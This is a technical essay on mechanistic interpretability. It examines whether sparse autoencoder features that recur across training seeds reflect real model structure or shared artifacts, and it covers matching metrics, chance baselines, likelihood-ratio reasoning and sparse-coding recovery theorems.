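# When Features That Reappear Across Training Seeds Are Artifacts Rather Than Structure

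## What it means for a learned feature to reappear

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. They study the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the network processes an input. In a language model, each layer produces a list of these numbers, called a vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The individual entries of the vector, called neurons, are poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

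Many researchers look for directions instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes each feature of the input as having its own direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed mix of neurons, and the further an activation reaches along it, the more strongly the feature is present. In this account, a network can represent more features than its activation vector has dimensions, which is called superposition.

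*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three unit vectors in a plane represent three features. The vectors are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength *t*, a reading along its own direction returns *t* and readings along the other two return −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

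### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, and that nobody has the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn it by rebuilding activations from a few active units chosen from a large set. For an activation $x$ and an SAE with more units than $x$ has entries, the computation is

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

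The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the biases turn $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per unit, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those columns, each scaled by its coefficient.

In the L1 form, which Bricken and colleagues used, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimizes

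$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favor of a TopK rule: $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Researchers usually hold the decoder columns at length one. Without that constraint, training under an L1 penalty could cut the penalty for free by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns.

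Each unit of an SAE is called a latent. It has an encoder direction, which detects something, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. All the decoder directions from one run make up its dictionary. A feature is the property or direction that a latent is taken to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) distinguishes between latents and features, which is useful because the question is often whether a latent corresponds to anything in the model.

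In an invented example, activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder directions are the same, the biases are zero and $k = 1$. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one latent reconstructs the activation exactly.

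But (3, 4) also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), an equally exact reconstruction that uses two latents. An L1 penalty would also favor the single latent, because its coefficient is 5, while the other two sum to 7. Both decompositions fit the activation, so the sparsity rule determines which one the SAE uses. If the network had written two separate features that happened to be active together, this SAE would still use one latent.

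With ReLU and the same weights, all three latents would fire and the reconstruction would be (6, 8), so training has to turn the encoder directions away from each other. Bricken and colleagues observed such offsets between latents with similar decoder directions, which are one reason a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire on the evaluated data. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends on how much data is evaluated. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in a window of that length. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that some of the latents it counts as dead do fire occasionally.

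An ultra-rare latent fires on a tiny share of inputs, for example fewer than one token in 10,000. Rarity alone does not show that it is an artifact. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, and a topic a little over thirteen times rarer would fall below that threshold.

A dead latent, one that never fires, receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its direction stays near its starting point. Including dead latents in a comparison therefore raises the measured agreement between runs with the same initialization and lowers it between runs with different ones. Two common ways to reduce the number of dead latents are resampling, which re-initializes them during training, and an auxiliary loss, which trains them on whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct.

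### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In SAE training, these include the initial weights, the order of the activations and sometimes which activations are used. Papers differ on which of these the seed controls, so "stable across seeds" is a different claim in different setups. Paulo and Belrose vary only the initial weights, and every SAE sees the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, do the same, and caution that the shared order probably makes their runs easier to match. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) uses one seed for both the initial weights and the text samples. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examine a method whose runs took their data in different orders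 but began from identical decoder directions.

Researchers can also vary the seed of the model under study. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the same text from different initial weights. They then trained SAEs on each, using activations from different tokens. Their experiment compared features across separately trained models, whereas most multi-seed studies compare SAEs trained on the same model.

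Disagreement between SAEs trained on one fixed model must come from the SAE runs, but disagreement across two models may come from the SAEs or from the models themselves. Two dictionaries for the same layer of one model lie in the same space, so a researcher can compare their directions by angle. Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so Bricken and colleagues instead correlated the firing of latents over the same tokens. Agreement between models supports a broader claim, but the SAE method could still be producing it, because both models are decomposed in the same way.

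### Why recurrence looks like evidence

Researchers commonly infer that a feature is real if it reappears across training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that such a feature is more likely to be a stable abstraction from the data than an artifact of one run. Brzozowski and Chung describe the same reasoning, that a recurring direction is more likely to reflect real computation than a local optimum peculiar to one run, but argue that it holds only if the runs converged.

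Recurrence is an appealing test because it doesn't require a list of a language model's true features, which nobody has. Song and colleagues point out that it also saves labor, because researchers can carry an explanation over to a matching feature instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch. Recurrence also matters when researchers edit a model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) observes that anyone who expects removing a feature to have the same effect in another run's SAE assumes that the feature belongs to the model and not to one training run.

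The larger hope is that SAEs might enumerate everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose note that this seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition, and when they compared two large SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had counterparts. With so few matches, the features that do reappear look like the trustworthy part of the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds, but advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

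Bricken and colleagues acknowledged early on, in a note, that agreement between models suggests that features are "real" but that the features might still come from the dictionary learning process, if it produces them "in some consistent way".

### Structure and artifacts

Structure is a property of the model's representations or computation that exists regardless of which decomposition a researcher applies. A run-specific artifact is a feature that results from one run's random choices and rarely appears in other runs. A systematic artifact results from something all the runs share, so it recurs as reliably as structure does. The ultra-rare latents that share one encoder direction in every run are a likely example. The researcher Neel Nanda took their recurrence as a sign of something true about the model, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later attributed it to the L1 penalty and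 the bias at the encoder's input.

Runs can have a good deal in common besides the model.

| Shared by the runs | How it can produce agreement | What would vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The loss favors one way of splitting or merging directions, as with the activation (3, 4) above | A different sparsity rule |
| Optimizer | The update rule moves idle weights the same way every time | A different optimizer or learning rate |
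| Initialization | Runs start from the same directions and stay near them | Independent random starts |
| Data | The sample over-represents some kind of text, and every run spends latents on it | A different corpus |
| Data order | Every run meets the same examples while its weights are still forming | A separate shuffle for each run |
| Metric | The similarity measure accepts unrelated directions as matches | Another measure, checked against a random baseline |

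Unlike the rest, the metric can create false agreement after training has finished. Brzozowski and Chung explain that if all the vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small regardless of what the vectors encode, so a measure that depends only on angle will rate them as similar.

### Recurrence as a likelihood ratio

How far recurrence should move a researcher's opinion depends on two probabilities. Write $R$ for the event that a feature found in one run returns in another. The likelihood ratio is

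$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{structure})}{P(R \mid \text{artifact})},$$

and the odds that the feature is structure, after seeing it return, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

As an invented example, suppose that a feature reflecting structure reappears with probability 0.9 and a run-specific artifact with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 90, so a researcher who began at even odds and saw the feature reappear should now be about 99% confident that it reflects structure. If the alternative is instead a systematic artifact, which also reappears with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the researcher should stay at even odds.

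Training more seeds does not help distinguish structure from a systematic artifact. If the runs are independent once the cause is fixed, each new recurrence multiplies the odds of structure over artifact by the same ratio. For a systematic artifact that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however many times the feature recurs. For a run-specific artifact the ratio is 90, so two recurrences multiply the odds by 90 × 90 = 8,100.

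*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's reappearance probability as the chance that an independently seeded SAE contains a close match, and estimates it by the share of other runs that contain one. The number of matching runs follows a binomial distribution. The paper's main set-up trains 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons per feature, enough to estimate a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.03. But a more precise estimate cannot separate structure from a systematic artifact in the invented example, because both would give a probability of 0.9.

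In practice, a researcher does not know which kind of artifact a feature might be. Suppose that one artifact in ten is systematic, which is again an invented figure. The chance that an artifact returns is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and the ratio for one recurrence drops from 90 to about 9. A second recurrence brings the combined ratio to just under 10, and further recurrences cannot raise it above 10. This ceiling is one divided by the systematic share of artifacts, so the value of a large multi-seed study depends on that share, which the study does not measure.

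Recurrence can be stronger evidence of structure when the new run changes the shared cause that might have produced the feature as an artifact. Suppose an SAE with a different sparsity rule would reproduce an artifact of the L1 penalty with probability 0.05 and a structural feature with probability 0.8. Recurrence would then favor structure by a likelihood ratio of 16. Training a second model from new initial weights does not change the SAE's objective, so an artifact of that objective can appear in both models.

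The same arithmetic applies to a feature that fails to return. With the first set of numbers, the ratio for an absence is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence against structure. But this result depends on structure returning nine times in ten. If the dictionary has too few latents for everything in the model, or if several sets of directions describe the same activations equally well, a real feature might return only three times in ten. The ratio for an absence is then 0.7/0.99, or about 0.7, which gives a researcher very little reason to discard the feature.

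## Measuring agreement between runs, and how much arises by chance

An SAE's latents have no fixed order. Shuffling them, while keeping each encoder direction with its decoder direction, doesn't change what the SAE computes. So measuring agreement between two runs requires first matching the latents in one run to those in the other, and different matching methods can give very different scores.

### Pairing the latents

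Most comparisons start from cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest score takes each latent in run A, finds its highest cosine with any latent in run B, and averages the results over the $m$ latents in A. This is mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

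$$\text{MMCS}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(a_i,b_j).$$

Brzozowski and Chung trace it to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who compared learned dictionaries with known features and with dictionaries of other sizes.

Under MMCS, several latents in A can have the same latent in B as their best match. One-to-one matching forbids this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

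$$H(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(a_i,b_{\pi(i)}).$$

A latent's assigned partner cannot be closer than its nearest neighbor, so $H$ never exceeds MMCS.

In an invented example, run A has the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and run B has (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
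| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

All three latents in A have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbor, so MMCS is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.87, and every latent in A has a match above 0.7. The best one-to-one pairing is $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, which averages (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.53 and has only one pair above 0.7. MMCS also depends on the direction of comparison. For the latents in B, the best matches in A have similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0, so MMCS is also about 0.53.

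Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and call a feature shared only if both matchings pair it with the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. If the encoder matching in the example paired $a_1$ with $b_3$, because those two latents detect similar things, no latent would count as shared.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute value of each cosine before matching one-to-one, and calls the average over matched pairs PW-MCC. Taking absolute values suits classical dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative, so a direction and its opposite are interchangeable. But the coefficients of a ReLU SAE are never negative, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction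 in opposite ways, and PW-MCC would still count them as a perfect match.

On language models, the choice between many-to-one and one-to-one matching has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same fraction of shared features with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a match. When they repeated their analysis with one-to-one matching, they got almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap between the two sets equal to 97.8% of their union.

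Adding the encoder condition can matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits from three seeds. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule. That rule also requires one-to-one matching, so the encoder condition may not account for the whole gap.

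### The 0.7 threshold

Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and the component of one along the other accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of its squared length. Two latents that both match a third at this threshold can be perpendicular to each other, so matching is not transitive.

The threshold has some empirical support. Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs fall into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group, and any cutoff in the gap between them sorts most pairs the same way. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then rate how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1 out of 10, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Similarity in meaning therefore rises somewhere near the customary threshold, although the upper bin is too wide to locate the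 rise exactly.

Li checked whether matched latents have the same effect on the model. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, then separately removed its partner's, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Among pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, the pass rates were 59%, 79% and 89% in three settings. No pair below the threshold passed in any of them. In these models, the 0.7 threshold therefore kept every pair that behaved alike, but also many that did not. Fitting the two thresholds to the outcomes in a separate development setting gave 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

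Geometry explains much of the gap between 0.7 and 0.96. Suppose two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, and their decoder directions have cosine $c$. The squared difference between their contributions is then $2-2c$ times the squared size of either one. At $c = 0.7$ this factor is 0.6. Li's standard, applied at the edited layer instead of at the output, would require a factor of at most 0.25, so $c$ would have to be at least 0.875, and higher if the latents did not fire identically.

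Matching decoder directions also doesn't show that two latents fire on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a decoder cosine of 0 and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The first case could arise if each run's latent fired on a different half of a feature's occurrences. This matters more for claims about individual latents than for comparisons of training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents of an image model in two ways, by decoder direction and by the images on which they fire, and the ranking of the methods was the same for both.

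### Which latents to count

The percentage of shared latents also depends on whether dead latents are counted. Including them can raise or lower the percentage, depending on whether the runs started alike. Jedryszek and Crook report figures for all latents and for "alive" ones, which they define by an encoder–decoder cosine above 0.1 rather than by whether they fire. With one combination of weight penalty and initialization, counting only alive latents raised the shared fraction from 12.5% to 22.5%. With another, it lowered the fraction from 3.2% to 0.6%. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid a cutoff by weighting each latent by its average squared activation, which gives dead latents no weight.

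Duplicates have opposite effects under the two kinds of matching. If run A contains ten copies of a direction and run B contains one, they count as ten good matches in MMCS from A to B but only one in one-to-one matching. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data built from 80 known features. Their dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, which they attribute to different runs using the spare latents in different but equally good ways. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a comparison with the 80 true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while a comparison between two runs must match all 160.

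### The best match between random directions

Among thousands of candidates, even a meaningless direction will have a fairly close match. How close depends on the number of candidates $M$ and the number of dimensions $d$.

The cosine between a fixed direction $a$ and a uniformly random unit vector $b$ in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.09 in 128 dimensions. Since $b$ is equally likely to point in any direction, we can choose $a$ as the first coordinate axis, so the cosine is the first coordinate of $b$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the square root of that average gives the typical size.

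When $d$ is large, the cosine approximately follows a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $M$ independent candidates, the expected number above $t$ is about $Me^{-dt^2/2}$. The best match should lie near the point where this number falls to one:

$$Me^{-dt^2/2}=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}}.$$

For $M = 8{,}192$ and $d = 128$, $\ln M$ is 9.01, and the estimate is $\sqrt{18.02/128}\approx 0.375$.

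This is somewhat too high, because the tail of a normal distribution is thinner than $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The standard second-order correction gives

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(\sqrt{2\ln M}-\frac{\ln\ln M+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln M}}\right).$$

With the same numbers, the bracket is 4.245 − 0.557 = 3.688, and dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ = 11.31 gives 0.326. The average of the best match is a little above this typical value, but cosines have a slightly thinner tail than the normal distribution. These two small effects nearly cancel, so the average is about 0.33.

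The baseline rises slowly with the number of latents and falls quickly with the dimension. The table gives the results of both formulas for this example and for dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B.

| Dictionary | $d$ | $M$ | Leading estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 128 | 8,192 | 0.375 | 0.326 |
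| GPT-2 | 768 | 16,384 | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 0.165 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.076 | 0.068 |

In all of these, a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Even in 128 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has such a match among 8,192 candidates is less than one in five billion. Chance matches are much more likely in small synthetic tests. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, which uses 16 features in 8 dimensions, a random direction has about a 44% chance of an absolute cosine above 0.7 with at least one of 16 random candidates, and its best match averages about 0.68.

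The baseline also has to suit the metric. For SAEs on Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook cite 0.035, the expected absolute cosine between two random vectors in 512 dimensions. It suits their purpose of measuring how nearly perpendicular the latents within one dictionary are, but it would be about five times too low as a baseline for the best match among 16,384 candidates.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a baseline from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines, and its predictions come within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu reports agreement as a multiple of this baseline. In one 128-dimensional model, an MMCS of 0.73 was 2.44 times random, which puts the baseline at about 0.30. Such multiples are hard to compare across models, because perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times random in that model but almost 15 times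 random for the Llama dictionary in the table. An alternative is to compute how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement a score covers,

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0},$$

where $s$ is the score and $s_0$ the baseline. Liu's 0.73 then becomes 0.61.

Adjusting for chance can change a conclusion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the subspaces that a cluster of latents spans in SAEs from different seeds, where a subspace is the set of all directions that combinations of those latents can produce. The agreement score was 0.683 for GPT-2 and 0.274 for Pythia-6.9B, but random subspaces of the same sizes would score 0.592 and 0.029. GPT-2's random score is high because its cluster fills more than half of the available dimensions. After rescaling to account for chance, GPT-2 scores 0.22 and Pythia-6.9B scores 0.25, so GPT-2 no longer looks more consistent.

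### The two peaks of 2023

The 2023 post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* was an early test of SAE matches against chance. It examined six SAEs trained on the same 128-dimensional layer of a small transformer, with different random initializations and between 256 and 8,192 latents. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, the post recorded the highest cosine with any latent in a larger one. For the 1,024-latent and 8,192-latent dictionaries, these maximum cosines formed two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1.

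These are the dimensions of the worked example, and the lower peak is about where the corrected formula predicts. The post also compared the whole shape of the distribution below 0.5 with that of random Gaussian dictionaries of the same sizes. The learned and random distributions were almost as close to each other as the random ones were to one another, with distances within a factor of two.

So the latents in the lower peak were no more related to the larger dictionary than random vectors would be. They may not all be artifacts, though. The post suggests that they might be dead, fit noise, or be meaningful features that the larger SAE failed to learn, but it has no evidence to distinguish these explanations.

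The lower peak does not match the random-vector baseline in every SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that latents in Pythia-160M whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33. This is close to the lower peak, but more than twice the baseline of about 0.15 for that dictionary. Many of those latents must have had partial counterparts, or the two dictionaries must have shared some broad orientation.

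The comparison showed that chance did not produce the upper peak. The post describes the latents there as "speculatively" the real features, and notes in a footnote that it does not address whether the features are meaningful. All six SAEs decomposed the same layer of the same model under the same L1 penalty, so a direction that the penalty favored regardless of what the model was computing would also have appeared in the peak near 1. The post also found that latents with a close match in one larger dictionary usually had one in another, but a systematic artifact would repeat in the same way.

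The share of latents with close matches also depended on dictionary size. It was more than 90% in the 256-latent dictionary and less than 25% in the 4,096-latent dictionary, although the larger dictionary had more close matches in total.

### When every direction contains the same mean

The random baseline assumes that unrelated directions are spread evenly around the origin. This assumption fails for directions that get a large average from the activations, and a simple model shows how high their cosines can be.

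Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part $\mu$ and an individual part $u_i$, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other and have equal length. The cosine between any two of the vectors is then

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

the share of the squared length that comes from the common part. The individual parts have nothing in common, and still the cosine can be as high as one likes.

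Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect on k-means centroids, which are the averages of clusters of similar activations. Some SAE methods use them as starting directions. Subtracting the mean activation first, which is called centering, removed almost all of the similarity:

| Model | Mean pairwise cosine, uncentered | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.298 | −0.001 |

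Those are averages over all pairs, and the best match would be higher. With 4,096 centroids in 768 dimensions, chance gives a best match of about 0.13. If a common part contributes 0.362 to every pair, the best match rises to roughly 0.362 + 0.638 × 0.13 ≈ 0.44. A researcher who compared this with the chance level of 0.13 would conclude that the runs agreed more than three times as well as chance. Unrelated directions would pass 0.7 only if the common part supplied about two-thirds or more of their squared length.

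Standard SAEs are less exposed to this problem than centroids, because the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ can absorb the mean, so the decoder directions need not contain it. In the Pythia-70M SAEs of Jedryszek and Crook, the average absolute cosine between latents of one dictionary was at most 0.043 without weight regularization, close to the 0.035 expected of random vectors. This average is easy to compute for any dictionary. If it shows that the latents share a common direction, the latents of a fair baseline must be similarly aligned with one another. Lim and colleagues, for instance, use a rotated dictionary, which preserves the angles between latents.

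### What a random baseline leaves open

Researchers have begun to report baselines routinely. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, gives the matched cosine between runs alongside the figure for two random dictionaries of the same size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a random baseline for every stability score and shows why baselines are needed. With limited training, the reconstruction error appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of its random baseline.

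A score well above the baseline rules out the explanation that the best match is only the closest of many unrelated directions by chance. If run-specific artifacts point in random directions, such a score also makes the probability that one reappears, as used in the likelihood ratio, very small.

That condition can fail because SAEs learn from activations, which rarely fill their space evenly. If all the latents from two runs lay within the same 20 of 128 dimensions, the relevant $d$ would be 20. The best of 8,192 random matches would then typically be about 0.73, and most of the meaningless directions would pass the usual threshold.

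A baseline that keeps the spread of the data can test for this. Li trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same covariance (the same spread in every direction) as the real activations, and matched their latents to those of the real SAEs. Across the two main settings with this control, one of 5,120 pairs passed the ablation test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE features matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of the principal components. So the spread of the data does not account for most of the agreement in either study.

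Neither control accounts for agreement that comes from causes the real runs share. A random dictionary does not share the runs' training objective or starting point, so it cannot reproduce agreement that comes from either. For instance, the archetypal SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined start from the same k-means centroids and can score far above any random dictionary before training begins.

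## What recovery theorems for sparse coding guarantee

Suppose that each activation really is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. Whether a learning method must then find that list is a mathematical question, and researchers in signal processing and neuroscience worked on it before SAEs existed, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Their usual model is

$$x = Da + e.$$

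The generating dictionary $D$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, one column for each true feature. The vector $a$ has $m$ coefficients, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. The term $e$ is noise, and the researcher sees only $x$.

The columns of $D$, like an SAE's latents, have no fixed order. Their signs and lengths are also arbitrary, because the coefficients can be adjusted to cancel any change: $Da = (DS^{-1}P^{\top})(PSa)$ for any permutation matrix $P$ and any diagonal matrix $S$ with no zeros on its diagonal. Recovery therefore means recovery up to order, sign and scale.

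The theorems come in three kinds. Uniqueness theorems show that no dictionary other than $D$ explains the data sparsely. Local identifiability theorems show that $D$ is a local minimum of a loss function. Convergence theorems show that an algorithm reaches $D$ from a good enough starting point. A dictionary can be unique even if no practical algorithm can find it.

### Uniqueness

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, treat the case without noise. They require that no two different $k$-sparse vectors give the same activation, which is called the spark condition. It amounts to saying that any $2k$ columns of $D$ are linearly independent, so $d$ must be at least $2k$. Given enough varied samples, they prove that

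$$Da_i = Bb_i \text{ for all } i,\ \text{with every } b_i\ k\text{-sparse} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = BPS,\quad b_i = PSa_i.$$

They assume nothing about how anyone found $B$. Any method that reproduces the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes has found $D$.

The proof is short when $k = 1$. Each sample is then a multiple of one column of $D$ and also of one column of $B$. If two columns of $D$ corresponded to the same column of $B$, they would be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So the columns of $D$ and $B$ correspond one to one.

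For larger $k$, the samples that use a given set of $k$ features span a $k$-dimensional subspace. With enough samples in each subspace, at least $k$ of them must also share a set of columns in $B$, so both dictionaries produce the same subspaces. Intersecting these subspaces identifies individual columns. For example, the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_3$ only along $d_1$. But if features 1 and 2 always occur together, no intersection isolates $d_1$.

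The proof needs a huge number of samples. With random coefficients, $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples are enough, where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features from $m$. For 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, that is about $10^{98}$ samples.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allow for noise. If $B$ reproduces every $Da_i$ to within a small enough $\varepsilon$, again with $k$-sparse codes, then

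$$\lVert D_j - (BPS)_j\rVert_2 \le C\varepsilon$$

for every column $j$, where $C$ depends on $D$ and the true coefficients. They also need far fewer combinations of features. It is enough for $m$ combinations to occur, provided that the ones containing a given feature have only that feature in common. Each combination still needs more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, although in small simulations a small fraction of the required total was usually enough.

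Their theorem also applies to a dictionary with too many columns. If each feature appears in $r$ of the combinations and $B$ has $s$ spare columns, the theorem guarantees recovery of at least $m-(r-1)s$ of the true features. With $m = 4{,}096$ and $r = 40$, 100 spare columns reduce the guarantee to 196 features, and 106 remove it.

Peng and colleagues prove a version in which the size of the competing dictionary and the number of active features can both vary. They assume that every combination of $k$ true features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and they consider only competing dictionaries that satisfy a quantitative form of the spark condition. A smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must then use at least $2k$ features on some input, and a dictionary of any size must use at least $k$.

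### Local identifiability

Training minimizes a loss, and the dictionary that generated the data need not be a minimum of it. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, study the L1 problem

$$\min_{D',\,A'} \lVert A'\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad D'A' = X,$$

where $X$ holds $N$ samples and the columns of $D'$ have length one. Their main theorem covers a square dictionary, with $m = d$. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and follows a normal distribution when it is nonzero. Some samples can therefore have many active features, which the uniqueness theorems above do not allow.

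They measure coherence, or how far the columns overlap, by

$$\mu_2(D) = \max_j\Big(\sum_{l\ne j}\langle d_l,d_j\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2}, \quad\text{and require}\quad \mu_2(D) < 1-p-\sqrt{\frac{\pi m}{2N}}.$$

With $N$ of order $m\log m$, a realistic sample size, $D$ is then a strict local minimum of the loss with high probability. But the theorem does not rule out other local minima, so a run could end in one of them depending on where it starts. Gribonval and Schnass saw no others in two-dimensional experiments and left the general question for later work.

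SAEs usually have many more latents than their input activations have dimensions, so their dictionaries cannot satisfy this coherence condition. For any $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, $\mu_2$ is at least $\sqrt{m/d-1}$, which reaches 1 when $m = 2d$. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) uses a different analysis to extend the local result to dictionaries with more columns than dimensions.

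### Convergence from a good start

In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) analyze an algorithm that resembles SAE training. At each step it multiplies $x$ by the transpose of the current dictionary, sets small results to zero, and uses the reconstruction error to adjust the dictionary's columns. Unlike most SAEs, it has no separate encoder weights.

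Their assumptions are stricter than those of the uniqueness theorems:

- At most $k$ features are active, with $k$ below a small constant times $\sqrt d/(\mu\log d)$, where no two columns of $D$ have an inner product above $\mu/\sqrt d$.
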